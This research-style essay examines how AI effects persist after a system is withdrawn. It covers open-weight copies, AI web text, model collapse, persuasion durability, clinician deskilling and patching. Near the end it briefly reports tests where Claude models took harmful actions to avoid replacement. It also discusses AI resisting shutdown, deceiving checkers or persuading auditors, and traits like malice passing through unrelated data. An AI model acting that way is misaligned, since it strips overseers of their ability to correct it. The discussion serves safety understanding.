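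Some of these downloads may be automatic. Longpre and colleagues screen out old models by the age of the page, so an old model re-uploaded to a new page can pass the screen. Programs that had fetched the file from Runway's address may have switched to another one. The numbers show that the model remained easy to get, but they don't measure how many people kept making images with it.

Announcing a removal can increase the number of copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would ban models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users worked together to save the models in the short time before they disappeared. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* reports that more than 5,000 of them ended up on Hugging Face.

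Legal powers to withdraw a model have the same limit. As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, from August 2026, to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine one that refuses. These powers can be fully effective for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but the developer of an open-weight model can take down its own page and still cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 partly reflects this limit. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the people who build on their models.

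### Copies compared with banks of CFCs

Downloaded copies of an AI model resemble the CFCs in old foam and refrigerators. Thousands of owners still have them after the supplier has stopped providing them, and nobody has a list of those owners. But foam loses its CFCs as it leaks, while running a model doesn't use up the file. The number of copies therefore doesn't limit the model's total use, and that number falls only if people delete copies faster than they make them.

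Let N be the number of copies, c the number of new copies that each existing one gives rise to in a year, and r the fraction that people delete in a year. Then

dN/dt = cN − rN

N(t) = N₀ e^(−(r − c)t)

The number falls only if r is greater than c, and its e-folding time is then 1/(r − c). Nobody has measured either rate, so the table uses invented values. The table starts with 10,000 copies and assumes r = 0.5.

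| Copying rate c | E-folding time | Copies after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 67 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 820 |
| 0.4 | 10 years | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | The number stays constant | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | The number grows | 27,000 |

The average copy lasts 1/r, or two years, in every row. How long one copy lasts therefore tells us almost nothing about how long the model will be around, just as the four years that a molecule of carbon dioxide spends in the air say little about the fate of the excess. The closest parallel is methane, which slows its own removal. The e-folding time can also be written as

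1/(r − c) = (1/r) ÷ (1 − c/r)

which is the formula for methane's perturbation lifetime, with c/r in place of the feedback s. Methane's s is only 0.23, but for a popular model c/r could easily be above 1, and then there is no decline at all.

When the two rates are close, a small change in the copying rate can turn growth into decline, as happens in the table when c falls from 0.6 to 0.4. This is the best argument for taking down a model's main page even though copies survive elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says more generally that nobody can roll back an open release, but that halting downloads can still slow its spread. The Civitai case is a warning against advance notice, which gives people a reason to make copies and time to do it.

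The formula ignores differences in how often copies are deleted. A hobbyist may delete a large file to free up disk space, while an archive keeps one on purpose. Once the hobbyists' copies are gone, the number of copies falls at the archives' much lower deletion rate, just as the slowest reservoir controls the last part of a pollutant's decline. Many copies also exist in altered form, and taking down the original page does not remove them. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage models, mostly to make them run on ordinary computers, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

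Models also differ from CFCs at the end of the decline, because one surviving copy on a public page can supply everyone who wants the model, whereas the last 1% of a CFC in the air does roughly 1% of the damage. To be certain that a model is gone, people would have to delete every copy. If the number of copies started at 10,000 and fell with an e-folding time of 10 years, it would reach one after about 92 years.

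### How far obsolescence replaces a recall

Being unable to withdraw a model may not matter much if people stop running it. Nobody needs to delete an old file that has no users, and better models come out often.

Lambert and Brand provide some evidence for this from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models and counts the text they process. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of OpenRouter's traffic to open models. A year later their recorded share was zero. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so some use of Llama probably continued below that level. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so use fell more steeply there than it would at a company that has built a product around one model.

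Total downloads of Llama still rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, although Meta had released few new models. Automatic downloads must explain part of the increase, but people were also still building on Llama. It was the basis of about 11% of new model versions on Hugging Face in February 2026, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024. Use of an open-weight model can therefore fall sharply within a year or two of its peak, even while the number of copies grows.

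Many of the harms an old model causes, such as those from bad medical advice or insecure code, decrease as its users switch to other models. A developer can speed this up by replacing the model with a safer version, as the UK AI Security Institute suggests for harmful open models.

Obsolescence is less effective at ending a model's use when people want the model for its harmful feature. Someone who chose Stable Diffusion 1.5 for its light filtering has little reason to move to a newer generator with stricter filters, even if its pictures are much better. The average usage lifespan comes mostly from researchers looking for the best available tool, so it would be a poor guide to how long such a person, or anyone whose old model already meets their needs, keeps using it. Several generations of better image generators had appeared by the time Runway took down its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page, and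 people were still downloading copies of the model a year later.

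## How long AI-made text, images and code stay in circulation

Withdrawing a model stops it from producing anything new, but the text, images and code it has already produced stay wherever people put them. They don't wear out, but they leave circulation when someone deletes them, when the website that holds them closes, or when people stop reading or running them. Meanwhile, other sites copy them, archives store them, and AI developers collect them as training data, so a later model may reproduce them.

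### How quickly web pages disappear

There seem to be no direct measurements of how long AI-written pages last, but there are good figures for web pages in general. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* took a random sample of nearly a million pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected between 2013 and 2023, and checked in October 2023 which still existed. By then, 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were about a fifth of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023.

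A constant rate of loss doesn't fit these numbers. If a fifth of pages vanish in two years, the e-folding time is

2 years ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 9 years

and 67% should be gone after ten years. The 38% that Pew found implies an e-folding time of 21 years. Probably many pages vanish soon after publication and the rest last much longer, although the pages of 2021 may also have been less durable than those of 2013.

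Early losses are clearer for Twitter posts, because Pew followed the same posts from the start. In spring 2023, 10% disappeared within a week and 15% within a month. Had losses continued at the first week's rate, 36% would have gone in a month. About 6% of all the posts vanished and then reappeared, for instance when the platform lifted an account's suspension.

Pew tested whether a page's address still worked, but the text can outlast the address. Common Crawl has published its scans of the web as open archives since 2008, and developers use them to train language models (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). A page that its owner deleted in 2024 is still in every scan that captured it. Text can remain in use this way for decades. In the early 2000s a US regulator released about 500,000 internal emails from the failed energy company Enron, and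 *Outlier and collapse* (Zimmer, 2026) links that collection to the training data of today's models.

One rough clue to how long AI-written websites last is that He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, could still load pages from 92% of the 10,996 websites they identified as having mostly AI-written text. Some of these sites use abandoned addresses. Among the AI-written sites found through Bing searches, 1,669 had addresses dating from before 2023, and a third of those addresses had previously been empty or inactive. CGS.org once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

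### How much of the web AI has written

Recent estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from 10% to about 35%, partly because researchers studied different sets of pages. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from Common Crawl, both old and new. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at newly published pages, using the Internet Archive's oldest copy of each.

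| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in August 2026, AI-written or AI-edited | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages in August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in July 2026 with significant signs of AI authorship | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
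| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages in mid-2025, AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35% |
| He and Govindan | English websites archived in early 2026, mostly AI-written | At least 21% |

The two estimates for English pages, 10% and 33%, differ even though both teams used Common Crawl and the same detection program, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues report the raw share of pages the program flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, left out very short pages, and corrected for the AI text that detectors miss and the human text they wrongly flag. That correction depends on how well the test samples represent the real web, so the upward trend is more reliable than either percentage. The figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is also uncertain, because Pew Research Center found a publication date on only 10 to 15% of pages.

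According to Visokay and colleagues, the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The marketing firm Graphite, by contrast, found that the AI share of new English articles hardly changed between early 2025 and early 2026. The one-reservoir model explains part of this. If the web stays the same size, s is the AI share of all pages, p the AI share of new ones and τ the average time a page lasts, then

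ds/dt = (p − s) ÷ τ

The AI-written share of all pages rises until it equals the share of new pages, so it can keep rising after the share of new articles levels off. But the rise should then slow, and Visokay and colleagues found the opposite. With τ at 9 years, a rise of 8.1 percentage points a year would also require about 90% of new pages to be AI-written, more than twice what Dolezal and colleagues found in mid-2025. The pages in Common Crawl must therefore be turning over faster than Pew's figures suggest. This may be because the web is growing, the archive favours new pages, or owners are rewriting old pages with AI.

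Some of this text has little effect because few people read it. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. They found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked group, mostly small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the highest. But search engines don't filter it out. When He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, the first ten results included at least one mostly AI-written site for 44% of the questions, and such sites ranked only slightly lower than others. Pages that no human reads can still end up in a training set.

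Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and the rate of false statements, but they did find that AI-written pages resembled one another in content more than human-written ones did. Their study covers only text, and they note that images and video still need comparable surveys.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" spread from scanned journals through published papers to language models. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two unrelated mistakes. When two papers from the 1950s were digitised, the software ignored the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the other. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers. The Farsi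 words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique.

A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on papers. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the chemist told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud. Magazinov found more examples through Google Scholar and suggested that the phrase came from the merged columns. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that checks 130 million articles a week for known signs of fraud, now searches for the phrase.

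Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) didn't produce it. GPT-3 (2020) consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the team concluded that the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl.

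The test shows that the models learned the phrase, but not that they put it into the papers. The 2017 and 2019 papers are older than GPT-3. Magazinov suspects that a model may have produced the phrase in a later text, and that a network of fraudsters then copied it from paper to paper. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

Publishers have removed very little of it. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper used the supposed technique on cellulose from bacteria. Elsevier corrected the wording only later.

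Removing the phrase from training data is harder still. Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes of data, and many developers don't disclose what they train on. A filter that drops every page containing the phrase would also drop the pages that explain the mistake, and each new article about the mistake puts more copies of the phrase online. This is an easy case, because the phrase is distinctive and someone happened to notice it. Snoswell and colleagues think models very likely contain other such errors that nobody has found.

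### What happens when models train on AI text

Models trained on the output of earlier models can get worse, which researchers call "model collapse". Whether this happens depends largely on whether developers keep the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which went into the training data for a fresh model. The error on test stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping the original data helped even though it was AI-made.

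A simplified mathematical version makes the reason clear. Each generation fits a linear formula to data that the previous formula produced, and adds an error e of its own. If each dataset replaces the last, every error carries over in full, and the total after n generations is n × e. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only one part in i of the data at generation i. The errors count as squares, so that generation adds at most e ÷ i², and the total stays below

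e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64 e

In a third version, developers discard the original data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time. Each generation then adds e ÷ i to the error. The table gives the total error in multiples of e.

| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger datasets | Add to the data (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
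| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Larger datasets slow the growth of the error, but only keeping the original data puts a ceiling on it.

Image generators did worse. The same team trained them on photographs of faces, and quality declined slowly even when the team kept the photographs. Later generations still produced both men and women but seemed to lose details such as glasses. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) regard this kind of loss, where whatever is rare in the data disappears, as the realistic danger. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and argue that the most alarming predictions wrongly assume developers throw away all earlier data.

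Researchers still disagree about how much AI text is too much. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. But Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) and found that, with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Textbooks that an AI had written from scratch did clearly worse when used alone. This may be because a rephrased page keeps most of its human author's content, whereas an invented textbook contains only what the model had already learned. Kang and colleagues tested one generation of training, so their result doesn't rule out a slow decline over many.

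A theoretical paper, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), supports the same conclusion. In its analysis of networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data comes from a stable source, and collapse spreads from models that have no such source.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

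AI output can also pass a trait to a later model through data that seems unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything except numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

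Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that earlier training had made malicious, the copy gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, even though the team had also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Deleting every text that mentions a trait therefore doesn't guarantee that the trait is gone. But the effect generally failed when the two models had different starting points, so it matters most to a developer who trains a new model on the output of a closely related one, and much less for the mixture of AI text on the open web.

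Models carry other traces of the models they derive from. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test for whether one model derives from another. It checks whether the suspected derivative's predictions reflect the order of the original's training data, and it works even if the derivative has been trained further.

Text about AI can affect models in a more obvious way. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the training text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Given scenarios with a choice of actions, a model trained on the ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Extra documents about AI misbehaviour raised the rate, while extra documents about good behaviour cut it to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these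 differences but didn't erase them.

So a story or a warning about a dangerous AI may slightly encourage the behaviour it describes. That is a poor reason to stop writing warnings, since the same experiment suggests developers can offset the effect by adding other text, without removing anything.

### What machine unlearning can remove

Machine unlearning is the closest thing to a sink for what a model has already learned. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, say it succeeds only when nobody can distinguish the resulting model from one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Retraining from scratch without that data meets this standard by definition, but it is usually too expensive for a large model.

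Many methods that go by the same name use less computing power but only suppress the unwanted output, for example by training the model to refuse certain questions. The information often comes back when someone rephrases the question, asks in another language or trains the model a little further. Suppression is like covering lead-polluted soil with clean soil, which leaves the lead in place.

Even retraining has limits. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something like him, because models generalise from the data that is left. Developers also need to know what to remove. They could probably get rid of "vegetative electron microscopy" by retraining, since a computer can search for an exact phrase, but no search finds every page that an AI wrote. And retraining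 doesn't change the copies of the old model that people already have.

### Steel from before the bomb

Some people compare text from before 2022 to steel from before 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so steel made after the first nuclear tests picked up traces of radioactive fallout. Builders of very sensitive radiation detectors looked for older "low-background" steel, often from sunken warships. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website, named after this steel, that lists collections of text and images from before the spread of generative AI.

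New steel is now clean enough for most instruments because radiation from fallout has dropped. The average yearly dose peaked at about 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, the year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and has since dropped to about 0.005. It dropped partly because the tests stopped and partly because radioactive atoms decay at a fixed rate whatever people do. Half of any cobalt-60, for example, is gone after 5.3 years.

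AI text does not decay this way, and people are publishing it at a growing rate. If everyone stopped publishing it today, and AI pages disappeared at the rate Pew found for pages from 2013, 62% of them would still be online in ten years. Archived copies would remain after that.

AI-made text is also harder to detect than radioactivity in steel. A radiation counter works as well on new steel as on old, but free detectors of AI text have not kept up with newer models. When He and Govindan developed their method in 2025, it identified nearly all the test sites they had built with Wix, a website builder. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, they made 67 new sites, and the method missed all of them. A commercial detector identified all 67, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, against about $300 for the free method.

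In other respects, the comparison with old steel makes the situation look worse than it is. Old steel is scarce and gets used up, but anyone can copy a text archive from 2021 without depleting it, and the scan date proves that its contents are older than ChatGPT. Training also doesn't seem to need perfectly clean data, if the results of Kang and colleagues hold for larger models. The older text wasn't pure either. GPT-3 learned the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from data collected before 2021, and machine translation had already produced much of the web in less widely spoken languages. Archives of older text are worth keeping, but they contain nothing about later events, and waiting won't make newer text cleaner.

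### AI-written code in software

Code tends to stay in place because other code depends on it. *Will It Survive?*, a 2026 study by Rahman and Shihab, tracked more than 200,000 pieces of code in 201 open-source projects. At any given age, AI-written lines were 16% less likely to be changed than human-written ones. Programmers may have left them alone because the code was good, or because nobody understood it well enough to change it. When programmers did change AI-written code, they were fixing a fault in 26% of cases, compared with 23% for human-written code.

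Many flaws in AI-written code remain along with the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, also from 2026, ran automatic checking tools on more than 300,000 AI-written changes to public projects. Nearly a quarter of the problems those changes had introduced were still in the latest versions of the projects. Most were untidy or hard-to-maintain code, and only a small share were security flaws.

Fixing a flaw in an open-source project doesn't fix the copies already built into products. Companies use open-source code in routers, cars and factory machines, and some of these never receive updates, so the flaw remains until the owner replaces the device. Public copies of the faulty version can also still end up in the training data of the next coding model.

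## Which effects of AI fade once a system is switched off

A developer can withdraw an AI model within a day, but its effects on people may last much longer. Someone persuaded of a false belief by a chatbot may still hold it years after the chatbot is gone. People, organisations and computer systems have their own response times, as a lake does after acid rain. Measuring these times requires checking the effect again after exposure ends, and most studies of AI stop before then. The best evidence comes from persuasion experiments, where researchers control when the exposure stops.

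### Beliefs after a conversation with AI

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. In the first experiment, 60% of the believers then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to argue them out of the belief. The others talked to it about a neutral topic. On a 0-to-100 scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second.

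The team asked the same people again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in their belief since just after the conversation. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up. If they had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The study's data later turned out to contain errors. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the team applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a mistake in merging code added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The corrected data still show a drop of about 20% that lasts two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* also cites political scientist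 Brendan Nyhan, who has reproduced the results with his students in two experiments.

Political opinions drift back much faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults discussed policy questions with models instructed to persuade them. In the first, which had 29,560 participants, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

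The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 of the people whom the AI models and humans had tried to persuade rated their opinions again.

| What researchers measured | Effect at first | Time until follow-up | Effect at follow-up |
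|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | 16.8 points | 2 months | No significant change |
| Political opinions, GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | About 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% left |
| Political opinions, several AI models (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 1.9 points, or 14% |
| Political opinions, human persuaders (same study) | 7.3 points | 5–10 months | 0.4 points, too small to tell from zero |
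| Donations to charity after talking to AI (same study) | 21 pence of a £1 bonus | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

Changed opinions don't seem to decay at a fixed rate. If they did, an effect with 39% left after one month would have an e-folding time of about one month, and less than 0.01% would be left after ten. The 2026 follow-up found 14% left. As with carbon dioxide, much of the effect fades early and the rest lasts much longer. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different models and questions, and the 14% could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

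It is less clear why the conspiracy believers didn't drift back. One possible reason is that they had learned specific facts about a specific claim, whereas people hear arguments about tax or immigration every week, and these push their opinions back towards where they started. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, a 2026 experiment with 400 people, doesn't settle the question. It found that a conversation with AI made participants readier to admit they might be wrong, and that the effect was just as large after 14 days, but two weeks is too short to tell whether the change lasts or slowly fades.

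AI can also plant false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told models to argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and participants' belief in it rose substantially. Later corrections reversed the effect. Like dredging a polluted lake, correction is a repair, and it works only if someone knows who was misled and can reach them. Those people are unlikely to come forward, because they may not realize they were misled. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

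All of these follow-ups came after brief conversations in paid surveys. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day keeps renewing the effect, just as steady emissions maintain the level of a short-lived pollutant. The experiments can't show what happens when a person who has confided in a chatbot for a year loses access to it.

### Whether doctors lose skills, and whether the skills come back

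Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on skills, because clinics record how often doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

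The team compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less attentive once they were used to the software.

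But this was an observational study of clinic records, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the team had no data on how long they spent looking. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest drops, which could partly be chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

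Patients were also slightly younger in the second period, but the drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study, and lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the Polish study can't show whether the drop reverses, because the doctors kept using AI on other days throughout. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors carried out before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

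| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. After it was switched off, they found about as many as they had at the start, once the team had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. On average, examinations in the last phase took place four to six months after those in the AI phase.

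Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may reverse once the AI is gone. That is plausible, but the Norwegian results can't confirm it, because nobody measured those doctors' unaided work during the AI phase. They may never have lost any skill. The experienced ones got no benefit from the software, so they may have relied on it less than the Polish doctors did. The results are also too imprecise to rule out a real fall among them from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Convincing evidence would show the same doctors getting worse without AI during a period when they use it on other days, then improving after it is removed.

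Other results are mostly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after the introduction of AI and found that their detection without it did not decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes this result, but doctors also learn from ordinary practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. For trainees, the worry is that they might never acquire the skill, and so would have nothing to recover. However, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that, among six doctors, those who had trained with AI later performed better.

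### Software flaws stay open until someone fixes them

A flaw in software stays until the owner of each affected computer installs a patch, the corrected version of the code, whereas opinions drift back by themselves and doctors may regain a skill just by practising. If AI finds a flaw and the details get out, switching off the AI makes no difference, because attackers already know where to look. Publishing the patch can also help attackers, since they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

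The response time here is how long patches take to spread. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. After a year, 8% were still open, whereas a constant rate of fixing would have left only 1%. Mass attacks began much sooner, after a median of five days.

Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, also persisted after it was announced. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) scanned the million most popular websites. Two days after the announcement, 11% of those that offered encrypted connections were still vulnerable. Patching slowed sharply after two weeks, and almost two months after the announcement 3% were still vulnerable. About three weeks after the announcement, the team began emailing the operators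 of some vulnerable systems, which raised the number who patched by 47%. Notifying operators can therefore shorten this response time, unlike the residence time of a gas.

AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws, so people have more of them to patch at once. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Five days later, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports no widespread break-ins. The danger was concentrated between disclosure and patching. The flaws were in the code before any model found them, so the audits probably made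 these websites safer in the long run.

Patching a flaw also doesn't undo what happened while it was open. A company can fix the flaw in an afternoon, but it can't get back a customer database that was stolen before then.

### How dependence raises the cost of switching off

An organisation that adopts an AI system can usually go back to its old methods for a while, because the staff still know them and the old forms and software still exist. Later, people who knew the old way leave, new staff learn only the new one, and other systems come to rely on the AI's output. Each of these changes makes the system harder to switch off. Dependence therefore prolongs a harm by delaying the decision to stop its source, whereas the response time begins only once the source has stopped. Subscribers' dependence on GPT-4o delayed its retirement in this way in 2025, when they got OpenAI to bring it back.

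On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the work that more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose over the same period.

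At least part of the recovery probably came from people regaining access to ChatGPT, not from learning to work without it. A country that switches off a system in this way causes disruption without ending use of the system.

The size of the effect is doubtful, however. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found more mixed effects in data on over 36,000 programmers. Experienced programmers did less routine work during the ban, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people could have come to rely on it heavily at work. A hospital or tax office that has used AI for ten years would presumably find it much harder to stop, but the Italian data can't be used to estimate how much harder.

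### Harms with no recovery time

Some harms are irreversible because nothing can restore what they destroyed. Australia's Robodebt scheme did both reversible and irreversible damage. It was a simple automated system, not a trained AI model, and between 2015 and 2019 it billed welfare recipients for debts that many of them didn't owe. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. A public inquiry also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

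A lasting loss of human control over AI would be permanent for a different reason. Every recovery described so far depends on people being able to stop the source, send the correction or install the patch. AI systems that could copy themselves, resist shutdown or deceive the people checking them might take that ability away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work for disasters of this kind because people would have no chance to try again.

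Nobody has observed a lasting loss of control over AI, so claims about one are forecasts, but researchers have observed things that might contribute to one. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and AI now out-persuades expert humans in text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Whether abilities like these will ever lead to a loss of control that people cannot undo is a matter of judgement.

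Sceptics reply that people have been able to correct most of the harms so far. OpenAI rolled back its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, corrections reversed the false beliefs AI had planted, and the PHP patches arrived before any mass attack. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that governments should build up society's ability to absorb and repair such harms, and warns that drastic measures against speculative disasters, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, could weaken that ability.

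The record is good reason to expect that people can keep correcting the ordinary harms of AI. It is much weaker evidence about a loss of control, because it comes from systems that people could still switch off. CFCs also had a good safety record for more than 40 years. However, we would also see a clean record if the danger didn't exist, and the argument for permanent harm gives no way to estimate how likely that harm is.

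The average duration of AI harms is also a poor guide to how quickly they fade. If 999 out of 1,000 harms end within a week and one never ends, the typical harm lasts less than a week, but the average duration is infinite. The disagreement is entirely about the harm that never ends. Developers can at least test for some of its warning signs before release, such as whether a model resists shutdown.
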